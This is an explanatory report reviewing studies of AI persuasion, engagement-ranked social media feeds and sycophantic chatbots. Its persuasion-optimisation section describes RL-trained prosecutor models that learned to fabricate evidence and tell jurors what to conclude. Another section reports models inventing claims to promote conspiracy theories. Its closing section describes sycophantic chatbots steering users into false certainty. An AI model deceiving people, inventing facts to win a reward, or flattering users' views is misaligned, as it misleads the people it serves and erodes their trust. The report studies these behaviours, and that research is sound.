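Hackenburg and colleagues tried to make the models more persuasive with a method that resembles the reward modelling in RLHF:

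1. They collected 56,283 conversations with GPT-4o and recorded how far each one changed the participant's opinion.
2. They trained a version of GPT-4o to read a conversation up to any point and predict how far the person's opinion would move. This was their reward model.
3. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the reply with the highest score.

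The method, which chooses among candidate replies, added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of two open Llama models. The smaller one, with eight billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9 and became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. Training the Llama models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations had no clear effect on persuasion.

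Model size and personal information affected persuasion less than many people had feared. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model trained with ten times as much computing power would be 1.6 points more persuasive. Telling the model about the participant's views, and in some tests their age, education and party, added 0.4 points. This small effect supports those who doubted that AI would make misinformation more effective by tailoring it to each reader.

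The most effective instruction was to present many good facts and pieces of evidence. Models given that instruction shifted people's opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the person's moral values, or drawing out their views before arguing, did worse than having no particular strategy. Across the eight strategies tested, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

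### More facts, fewer of them true

Another model then searched the web and scored 466,769 of the chatbots' claims for accuracy, from 0 to 100. Hackenburg and colleagues counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% of claims did. But asking for facts made the most persuasive models less factual:

| Model | Accurate claims with other instructions | Accurate claims when told to use facts and evidence |
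|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

Using the reward model to choose replies also lowered the Llama models' accuracy, but only by 2.2 percentage points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed between the two versions, so this comparison can't show that the company gave up accuracy to gain persuasiveness.

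More persuasive AI is not always less accurate. Among models that Hackenburg and colleagues trained in the same way for conversation, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training the Llama models to imitate successful conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 points without making them less persuasive. Accuracy fell when the researchers made a given model more persuasive through instructions or the choice of replies.

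The researchers also selected the 500 conversations they expected to be the most persuasive, given the model, instructions and training. These moved participants' opinions by 15.9 points. They contained 22.1 claims on average, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, while the average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. Multiplying these averages suggests that a participant in one of the 500 conversations read roughly six or seven inaccurate claims instead of one, and roughly 16 accurate claims instead of five. Participants rated their opinions on policy, so the results don't show which of these claims they believed.

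The accuracy figures depend on an automated fact-checker. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers, but the professionals checked only 198 messages, all from the older GPT-4o.

### Do the falsehoods do the persuading?

A more persuasive model might become less accurate because false claims persuade better than true ones, since the model can invent a statistic that fits its argument exactly. Or the errors might just be a side effect of making many claims, because a model that has to produce 25 claims in nine minutes starts to include doubtful ones.

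Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence for the second explanation. They told the larger Llama model to use made-up information, and it became no more persuasive. But this is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, or one extra inaccurate claim in every 40.

They also compared all the conditions in their experiments, using a formula of this kind:

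opinion change = a + b × (all claims) + c × (inaccurate claims)

If false claims persuaded better than true ones, c would be positive. In none of the three experiments was it significantly so.

False claims can make an AI system more persuasive even if each one is only as persuasive as a true claim, because each adds to the total effect. Suppose a campaign's chatbot has ten facts that favour its candidate, and each claim it makes moves a voter by 0.3 points. The ten facts move the voter by 3 points, and five invented claims would raise that to 4.5. A system that learns only from opinion change would therefore learn to invent claims whenever it ran short of useful facts.

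### When the evidence runs out

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, studied a persuader with a fixed supply of facts. They used 1,221 cases from an existing dataset that presents criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913 as a game of persuasion. One language model played the prosecutor and received a list of the evidence. Another played a juror, who couldn't see the list. The prosecutor made three arguments, and after each one the juror gave a probability of conviction. A neutral juror started at 50% and a stubborn one at 10%.

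Wei and colleagues trained the prosecutor by reinforcement learning. Its reward was the rise in the juror's probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. They instructed it to be honest about what it presented but did not reward it for honesty.

Before training, the smaller of the two main prosecutor models raised the stubborn juror's probability from 10% to 59% on average. After 100 training steps, it raised the probability to 96%. Over the same period, fabricated claims (claims about evidence that the list didn't support) rose from about one per game to more than six. Nearly every game against the stubborn juror now contained some false information, compared with 73% of games against the neutral one. The models also invented more when they tried to persuade a buyer to view a house or a patient to eat better, though they had trained on neither task.

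In this game, false information was among the tactics most closely associated with a large change in the juror's belief. This seems to conflict with the finding that falsehood has no persuasive power of its own, but the number of claims may explain this result too. Wei and colleagues adjusted for the case, the model and its instructions, but not for the number of claims, and a prosecutor with a short list of evidence can add claims only by inventing them. Logical argument was also associated with large changes in belief, and the reward did not favour it over invention.

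The experiment probably exaggerates how well these tactics would work on people. One habit that grew with training was telling the juror what to conclude, in phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief". A language model whose task is to report a number may obey such a demand where a person would bristle. The same model also played the juror and identified the fabrications, and the prosecutors were small. (Penalising such tactics during training reduced them, at some cost in persuasiveness.)

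### Lying, or losing track of the truth

One case is the 1804 trial of Francis Smith for the murder of Thomas Millwood. The evidence described weeks of rumours about a ghost in Hammersmith and a relative's warning to Millwood about his white clothes. One claim that Wei and colleagues classed as a fabrication was that nobody had reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing.

Wei and colleagues collected claims like this one and asked the prosecutor models whether each was true. They asked once outside the game, with the evidence in view, and once mid-trial, just before the point where the prosecutor had made the claim. They call it deception if the model recognises the claim as unsupported but makes it anyway, and hallucination if it accepts its own invention as fact. In this report's terms, deception is dishonest, while hallucination is honest but untruthful.

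Training for persuasion seems to have made the models both less able to tell what was true and less inclined to say it. Fabrications from late in training were easier to spot, which suggests that they had become cruder. Yet the trained models were worse at spotting any given set of fabrications than the same models had been before training. They also made more mistakes when playing the prosecutor than when not.

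The two are hard to separate completely, because a model that identifies a fabrication when asked about it may not have done so while writing it. Still, the result gives some support to Evans and colleagues' warning that rewarding false statements can produce a system that believes them.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In policy debates, both sides can usually find true facts. Conspiracy theories are a harder test for a persuader because most are false. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* that talking with a chatbot made people believe such theories less. Many people took this as a sign that AI could help true claims prevail over false ones. The three then worked with others to test whether a chatbot could also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories.

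Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and to rate how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. They then randomly assigned each person to a model that argued either for the theory or against it. Except in one experiment, the instructions allowed the model to make up evidence. The table shows the average change in belief:

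| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

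When GPT-4o was allowed to make things up, it was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at debunking them. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made little difference. However, debunking caused very large changes in belief more often. In the first experiment, 16% of people changed their belief by 40 points or more when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

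Claude made false claims about half as often as Grok and Gemini, and shifted people's beliefs at least as much. The models differ in many other ways, but this is a further sign that a higher proportion of falsehoods doesn't make an argument more convincing.

People who heard the model's case for a theory rated its arguments as stronger and more informative than did people who heard its case against the theory. In the first experiment, their trust in AI also rose more. These results weaken the argument that competition keeps assistants accurate.

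### What a duty to be accurate does

Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its power to promote conspiracy theories by more than 60% but left its power to debunk them almost intact. So an accuracy requirement can make a model much less persuasive or barely affect it, depending on whether the facts support its case.

Part of the drop occurred because GPT-4o didn't always follow the instruction to persuade. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory truthfully, it didn't really promote it, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it listed the facts. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, the model had only 64% of the effect it had without the truthfulness requirement.

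The model still seems to have paltered, picking out suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Even without the accuracy requirement, standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.5 points in the quarter of its conversations with the most accurate claims.

Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-5.2 to promote theories and allowed it to invent evidence. Even without an instruction to be accurate, it usually argued against the theories, and belief in them fell by 14 points. This result shows that a developer can build a capable model that resists such instructions, though the other three companies' models in the experiment mostly complied.

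Corrections also worked. After the experiment, the researchers told participants that the AI might have misled them, and GPT-4o went through its false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, belief dropped by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. One participant's belief that the government uses "chemtrails" to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99, then fell to 10 after the correction. But the researchers who had arranged the deception also corrected it within minutes, which a propagandist would not do.

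People were more careful about what they would share than about what they believed. After they heard the case against their theory, the proportion willing to share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. After they heard the case for it, the proportion rose by about 9 points with Claude and Grok, though this could be chance, and did not clearly rise with the other models. The posts were mock ones, so nobody risked their reputation with real friends.

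### Elections and expert opponents

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned voters to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election or the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. In the American experiment, with more than 2,000 people, the conversations shifted preferences by a couple of points on a 100-point scale, which one of the researchers described to Scientific American as "not a huge effect". About a third of the shift remained after a month.

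Lin and colleagues found that the model arguing for Donald Trump was less accurate than the one arguing for Kamala Harris, although both were instructed to stay truthful. In a commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), Vargiu and Nai trace such differences to gaps in what the models "know". An instruction to be accurate may therefore protect one candidate's audience better than the other's.

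Persuasion of this kind does not necessarily divide people. In the British experiments, the average effect was 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the model, compared with 9.4 overall. A chatbot that argued the same case to everyone would therefore tend to bring the two sides closer together, even if its case were false. It would have to argue a different case to each side to drive them apart.

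*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skilled people could persuade as well as AI. The researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, and paid them for preparing and for each success. The AI models moved people by about 13.9 points, compared with 8.3 for the debaters and 4.7 for ordinary people. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Their effect rose only to 9.7 points, a gain that could be due to chance.

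The AI's advantage came from speed and quantity. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. (Nobody could paste in prepared text, which may have held the debaters back.)

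The total number of claims a human or AI persuader made predicted how persuasive they were better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether the listener felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. The accuracy of a persuasive chatbot therefore depends on whoever builds and instructs it.

### How much of this would happen outside a survey?

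Campaigns have a harder time than researchers getting voters into such conversations, because the researchers paid most of these participants to give an argument several minutes of attention. Participants in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

It is also unclear whether chatbots are more persuasive than the methods campaigns already use. Lin and colleagues found larger effects than video advertisements typically produce, but that compares results from different studies. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared the two directly by randomly assigning people to talk with Claude 3.7 Sonnet or watch a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds. Across three issues, the two were about equally persuasive.

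The effects also fade. Five to ten months later, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the listeners from the trials that compared AI with experts. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had vanished.

A chatbot's effect on the average voter depends on how many voters it reaches. Suppose a chatbot moves everyone who finishes a conversation by 10 points, but only 1% of voters finish one (the reach figures here are invented). The average voter moves by 0.1 points at first, and if 15% of the effect is left by election day, that shrinks to 0.015 points. An advertisement that moves people by 0.5 points but reaches 60% of voters initially moves the average voter by 0.3 points, three times the chatbot's initial effect.

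The trials are still worth taking seriously, though. An effect still detectable after five months or more is unlikely to come only from participants telling researchers what they wanted to hear. AI also changed what people did with real money. In one of the 2026 experiments, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by about 21p, compared with about 7p for a professional fundraiser. Neither effect was detectable four and a half months later.

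The objection about reach is also weaker for an assistant that people already use, since its owner doesn't have to recruit anyone. Such an assistant could return to a subject many times, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect. But few people now go to a chatbot for election information, and someone who asks for a candidate's position on taxes may not stay for a ten-minute argument.

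A field experiment could measure influence in ordinary life. Researchers working with a campaign could invite a random half of a list of voters to talk with its chatbot. Months later, a survey that didn't mention the chatbot would ask everyone on the list about their opinions and about the facts. The comparison should include people who ignored the invitation, since low uptake is part of what the experiment is meant to measure. If the two halves gave the same answers, the laboratory results would be a poor guide to campaigns that have to seek out their audience. Misleading real voters on purpose would be wrong, so the chatbot would have to be as accurate as its makers could manage, and the researchers would count the false claims it still made.

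Researchers could more easily test whether falsehood itself persuades. One group could read 20 true claims, for example, while another reads 14 true claims and six false ones, followed by a full correction. If the second group's views changed more, making up claims would help even a persuader with plenty of true facts to use, and training for persuasion would be more dangerous than the present evidence suggests.

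## Do feeds ranked for engagement polarise people?

A campaign has to find voters who will talk to its chatbot, but people open their social media feeds unprompted, and a ranking system determines which posts they see first. Whether that system polarises them depends on which posts it ranks highest and how those posts affect readers.

### From predictions to a feed

X is the easiest platform to use as an example because it publishes much of its ranking code. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code X released in August 2026, roughly this happens when someone opens the "For You" feed:

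1. The system gathers a few thousand posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers.
2. For each post, a model makes about sixty predictions about this user, such as how likely she is to like the post, reply to it, copy its link or report it.
3. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight that X has chosen, and adds up the results.
4. It adjusts the totals (a post from a stranger loses a quarter of its score, for example), sorts the posts and shows about 35 of them.

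Step 3 amounts to this formula, where each p is a prediction and each w is its weight:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and reporting the post −234. Each weight multiplies the chance that a particular reader will take that action, and rare actions need large weights to make any difference. Some users concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, which is wrong because the weights don't apply to counts of likes or reports.

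Suppose two posts about the invented city's crime figures compete for the top of a resident's feed. One says, accurately, that the mayor published the figures late. The other says, falsely, that he hid them because crime had doubled, and calls his supporters accomplices. The predictions below are invented, but the weights are X's, which Foreground Digital (2026) lists on its marketing blog in *X published the real rules of reach*:

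| Action | Weight | Accurate post: chance | Points | False, angry post: chance | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Repost | 1 | 2% | 0.020 | 2% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.200 |
| Mark "not interested" | −43.2 | 0.05% | −0.022 | 0.2% | −0.086 |
| **Score** | | | **0.098** | | **0.154** |

The false post ranks first because the resident is four times as likely to reply to it, even though she is less likely to like it and more likely to dismiss it. With these predictions, the accurate post would rank first if replies had a weight below about 3.2. It would also rank first if the chance of her marking the false post "not interested" were above about 1 in 300.

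The formula doesn't measure accuracy or distinguish between kinds of reply, so a resident who is likely to reply "this is false" raises the post's score as much as one who is likely to praise it. However, X raises the weight on replies to 20 for original posts by people the user follows who also follow her, which may favour conversations between friends over quarrels with strangers.

Platforms change such weights often. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us* makes this point about the formula Twitter published in 2023, shortly before it became X. The experiments on X therefore tested earlier versions of the system.

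### What engagement ranking favours

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter's ranking over two weeks in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users and collected, for each, the first ten tweets that the ranking system would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

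The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations), were more partisan (0.24) and contained more hostility towards political opponents (0.24). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. After reading the ranked tweets, people felt worse about the other side (0.17) and slightly better about their own (0.08). The comparison tweets came from accounts people had chosen to follow, so a preference for angry accounts can't explain the difference.

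For each tweet, Milli and colleagues also asked participants whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Participants liked the ranked tweets slightly more than the recent ones overall (0.06), but they liked the ranked political tweets less (0.18). Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so engagement was a poor measure of which political tweets users said they wanted to see.

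But giving people what they ask for might not reduce division. Milli and colleagues rebuilt each person's feed from the ten tweets they most wanted to see out of about twenty. These feeds were less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because they contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and readers felt much the same about both sides as they did with the engagement feed. A feed that ranks posts by approval could therefore shield people from disagreement, as a sycophantic assistant does.

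Researchers asked 715 X users about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and compared each user's ranked feed with posts from the accounts that user followed. X was more likely to promote posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them, according to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). People respond to posts that offend them, and the system treats the response as a sign of interest.

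This is good evidence about what engagement ranking selects, but much weaker evidence that it makes people more polarised. Participants in the Twitter audit reported their feelings immediately after reading each tweet, and any irritation may have faded within hours. They were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hostile posts have a more lasting effect. In summer 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X completed an experiment with a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship.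 Posts with at least four of these features, called "hostile" here, made up about 11% of participants' feeds at the start.

For the first three days, the extension changed nothing. For the next seven, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed in one experiment (727 people, including a control group) and added extra ones in another (529 people, also including a control group). The day after the experiment ended, participants rated people of the other party on a feeling thermometer from 0 to 100:

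| Experiment | Exposure to hostile posts, compared with control | Warmth towards the other party | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | −91% | +2.1 | 0.2 to 4.1 |
| More hostile posts | +23% | −2.5 | −4.8 to −0.2 |

A 2025 study in *Science* by Piccardi and colleagues found that American partisans' feelings towards each other shifted by about two points in each direction, according to Northeastern University. The researchers calculate that those feelings had taken three years or slightly more to cool by that much.

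Both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be very small. But the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as would be expected if the posts were responsible. Also, 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that participants were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Oddly, a 23% increase in hostile posts had as large an effect as a 91% decrease. This may be because the extension added only posts that matched the participant's own politics, which presumably attacked the other party, but pushed down attacks on both parties. It could also be due to chance.

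While scrolling, participants who saw fewer hostile posts were about 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more were about 5 points angrier. But their emotions did not differ significantly in the survey afterwards.

Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant loss of engagement when they moved hostile posts down the feed, which bears on the argument that competition prevents companies from cleaning up their feeds. However, participants who saw fewer of these posts liked 4.2% of posts, compared with 5.0% in the control group, and reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. These differences could be due to chance, but if they are real, a company would probably notice them.

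The experiment also doesn't show that ranking for engagement is to blame, because the control groups used X's ordinary engagement-ranked feed. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. This seems to conflict with the Twitter audit, perhaps because Piccardi and colleagues saw only posts that X had already selected. If moderate posts need to be unusually interesting to be selected, the ones in the experiment would draw more engagement than moderate posts in general.

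### Switching the ranking off, and on

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta tested engagement ranking by giving some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead. According to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), these people used the platforms less and saw substantially different political content, but their attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. Piccardi and colleagues note that large experiments on exposure to like-minded sources also found no effect on attitudes.

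The Meta result is strong evidence that removing engagement ranking for one person does not quickly make that person less polarised. But it isn't evidence about what happens when someone *starts* using a ranked feed. Gauthier and colleagues could test this because about a quarter of the X users they recruited had already chosen the chronological feed.

In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned Americans to X's ranked feed or its chronological one and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final sample was 4,965 people. The table shows the effects in standard deviations:

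| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that the investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation combined | 0.00 | 0.00 |

None of the effects of switching the ranking off were statistically significant, but the first four effects of switching it on were. For example, 41% of the people who switched to the ranked feed had a negative view of Ukraine's president, compared with 33% of those who stayed on the chronological one.

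Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason why switching the ranked feed on and switching it off had different effects. The ranked feed led people to follow more conservative activists, and people who later switch to a chronological feed keep seeing the accounts they follow. However, users who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users in personality or in how they respond to politics. The difference remained after adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics, but unmeasured traits could still explain it.

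The changes in opinion seem to have come mainly from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Gauthier and colleagues caution that their sample was too small to test this reliably. If the difference is real, X's ranking may have increased issue polarisation by moving one side's views away from the other's, even though the two sides disliked each other no more than before.

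Musk owned the platform by then, but he may not have caused this. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016.

The experiment gives some support to Russell's argument that feeds change their users, since the ranking influenced whom people chose to follow. It doesn't show that the system did this to make them more predictable. The formula that X published in 2026 scores a post by adding up the actions a reader might take on it now, and has no term for how the post might change her opinions. But one of those actions is following the post's author, which has a weight of 4, so the formula can reward a lasting change in what she sees even though it counts only immediate actions.

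### How the results fit together

The experiments compared different things. A chronological feed still contains hostile posts from the accounts a person follows, while Piccardi and colleagues pushed nearly all such posts out of sight. If switching to a chronological feed removed a quarter of the hostile posts and the effect were proportional, warmth would rise by about 0.6 points (2.1 × 25/91), too little to detect reliably in an experiment designed to find effects of 2 points. This is only a rough estimate, because the experiment that added posts suggests the effect may not be proportional.

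The studies also measured different outcomes at different times. A tweet can annoy people for a minute, and a week of such tweets can leave them slightly colder towards the other party the next day. Neither result shows how they will feel after seven weeks, when they may have got used to the tweets. Their opinions on a current issue such as Ukraine may also be easier to change than their feelings about a party they have disliked for decades.

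Among platforms, X stood out in 2024 as a place people went for politics, so its algorithm has more political posts to rank than one that ranks a feed full of family photographs.

Russell's supporters could also reply that ranking changes what politicians and newspapers publish, which affects people with a chronological feed too. Suppose these changes lower everyone's warmth towards the other party by 8 points, and having a ranked feed lowers it by 1 more. An experiment that compares people with ranked and chronological feeds would find an effect of 1 point when the full effect was 9. Milli and colleagues note this limitation of both their own audit and the Meta experiment. It means these experiments could have missed a large effect, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

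People who stopped using Facebook in a 2018 experiment became less polarised, according to Gauthier and colleagues. This suggests that what people see on a platform can affect polarisation even where switching off its ranking does not.

Engagement ranking probably shows people angrier political posts than a chronological feed would, and hostile posts probably make people slightly colder towards the other party. But neither test of engagement ranking found that it increased affective polarisation, so any increase it causes in an individual over weeks or a few months is likely to be small.

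### Is hostile content also false?

None of these experiments measured whether posts were true. Milli and colleagues measured emotion, partisanship and hostility, and Gauthier and colleagues classified posts by political leaning and type of account, but posts with any of these traits can be true or false.

Biased evaluation of politicised facts is the closest to untruthfulness of Piccardi and colleagues' eight features. In an exploratory analysis, people whose feeds contained more posts with this feature felt colder towards the other party at the end of the study. But a post can treat facts in a biased way without stating anything false, and the analysis can't show that engagement ranking favours such posts.

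Gauthier and colleagues found that news organisations wrote about 27% of posts in the chronological feed but only 11% in the ranked one, while political activists' share was 22% in the chronological feed and 27% in the ranked one. Readers of the ranked feed may have been worse informed because they saw much less professional reporting, though the type of source doesn't determine whether a post is accurate.

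Even if hostile posts are more often false, a feed that favours them may contain only slightly more false claims. Suppose 20% of hostile posts and 10% of other posts contain a false claim, and ranking doubles the share of hostile posts in a feed from 10% to 20%. The share of posts with a false claim would rise only from 11% to 12%. The rise would be larger if engagement ranking also favoured false posts over equally hostile true ones, for instance because inventing a scandal is easier than finding one. These experiments did not test that possibility, which matters most for the claim that engagement ranking sacrifices truthfulness.

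### Language models as rankers

X has rebuilt its ranking around the technology behind its chatbot, Grok. The documentation published with X's code, *x algorithm*, describes the ranker as "a Grok-based transformer model that predicts engagement probabilities for each post". A transformer is the type of neural network that language models use. The documentation also says that X has removed every "hand-engineered feature", meaning signals defined by engineers, as PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops*.

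This changes how X makes its predictions, but the system still ranks posts by a weighted sum of expected engagement. A more accurate model could therefore make the problem worse. If a user replies mostly when she's angry, a model that predicts her replies better will more reliably find posts that anger her.

It may also make bias harder to find. Gregor Wiedemann of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research considers the new code less transparent than it seems. He says in the institute's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that earlier versions directly revealed preferences for Musk's posts. If a model learned a similar preference from data, the code would not show it. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the published code "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Engadget reports that X is the only major social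 network that publishes parts of its ranking code, so outsiders know even less about other platforms.

Language models can also rank posts by something other than engagement. Piccardi and colleagues used one to find hostile posts, and their extension delayed the feed by only about three seconds the first time a user opened it. A platform could use the same technology to find posts that people on both political sides approve of. How language models affect feeds will therefore depend largely on what companies use them to find.

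### What would settle it

To measure platform-wide effects, a company could randomly assign entire regions to engagement ranking or a chronological feed for a year or more. Researchers would compare how politicians and local newspapers wrote and how residents felt about the other party. Because posts travel between regions, the experiment would work best where people mostly follow local accounts. If the regions ended up equally hostile and equally divided, it would be implausible that experiments on individual users of that platform had missed a large effect.

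New users would be better subjects for testing the effect of turning engagement ranking on than people who had already rejected the ranked feed. A platform could randomly assign new users to a feed with or without engagement ranking when they joined, and add a third group whose feed was ranked for engagement but had far fewer hostile posts. If the third group ended up less polarised than the group with ordinary engagement ranking, hostile posts would be at least part of the cause.

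To find out whether engagement ranking favours falsehood, fact-checkers could assess a random sample of posts from each feed without knowing which feed each post came from. They would rate hostility separately and compare true and false posts that were equally hostile. Researchers should also test what each feed's users know about the events in those posts, since a feed could show people more false claims without making them believe any.

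## Do agreeable chatbots push users further apart?

An assistant writes a new answer for each person, while a feed can only choose among existing posts, so an assistant can tell both sides of an argument that they are right. If people come away surer of what they already thought, the two sides will move apart. But the answer may also tell them something new, and people often know less about the case against their own view.

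### One assistant, two opinions

Suppose Ana thinks it 60% likely that a new policing policy cut crime in her city, while Ben thinks it 40% likely. Both ask the same assistant. It gives Ana five true facts suggesting that the policy worked, and gives Ben five true facts suggesting that it didn't. Each fact has a *likelihood ratio* of 1.5, meaning that it is 1.5 times as likely to turn up if the side it supports is right as if that side is wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then gives

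new odds = old odds × 1.5^(new facts for the claim − new facts against it)

Ana's odds rise from 1.5 (60%) to about 11.4 (92%), and Ben's fall from 0.67 (40%) to about 0.09 (8%). The gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points to 84, although the assistant has told them nothing false.

Ana and Ben mistakenly treated the facts as a fair sample. If Ana had known that the assistant would find her five favourable facts whether or not the policy worked, she would not have counted them as evidence and would have stayed at 60%.

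Now suppose the assistant gives each of them five facts for their own view and three against it. Ana already knew four of the supporting facts and one of the opposing ones, and her 60% already reflects them. Only one supporting fact and two opposing facts are new to her, so her odds fall from 1.5 to 1, a probability of 50%. If Ben also already knew four of the facts for his view and one against it, he moves to 50% too, and the gap disappears even though the assistant gave each of them more facts for their own view than against it.

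Changing what they already knew changes the result:

| Facts for and against the user's view | Of these, already known | Ana | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 for, 0 against | None | 92% | 8% | 84 points |
| 5 for, 0 against | 4 for | 69% | 31% | 38 points |
| 5 for, 3 against | None | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| 5 for, 3 against | 4 for, 3 against | 69% | 31% | 38 points |
| 5 for, 3 against | 4 for, 1 against | 50% | 50% | 0 |

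So to predict whether an assistant will divide people, one needs to know how biased its answers are, which facts are new to its users, and how much those users allow for the bias.

### Belief spirals

Ana and Ben each asked once. In a longer conversation, the assistant's answer affects what the user says next, which affects the next answer. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, modelled this loop. They wanted to explain why some people become dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. (The Human Line Project, which they cite, has documented almost 300 such cases.) Each round of their model has four steps:

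1. The user states an opinion about some claim, choosing at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure of the claim, she asserts it 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot collects two relevant facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it, which again makes the likelihood ratio 1.5.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. If the reply is impartial, it picks one at random. If the reply is sycophantic, it picks whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, and makes something up if necessary.
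4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how many users became at least 99% sure of the falsehood at some point. Users started out 50% sure of it. Each misleading fact multiplies the odds by 1.5, so reaching 99%, or odds of 99 to 1, takes at least 12 more misleading facts than accurate ones (1.5^12 is about 130). With an impartial chatbot, the chance of reaching 99% is below 1%.

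When every reply was sycophantic, about half of the users became convinced of the falsehood. The rest became convinced of the truth, but only because they happened to lean that way at the start. People who began equally open-minded therefore ended up at opposite extremes. Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, significantly more users became convinced of the falsehood than with an impartial chatbot. A chatbot that made up facts without regard to the user's opinion did less damage.

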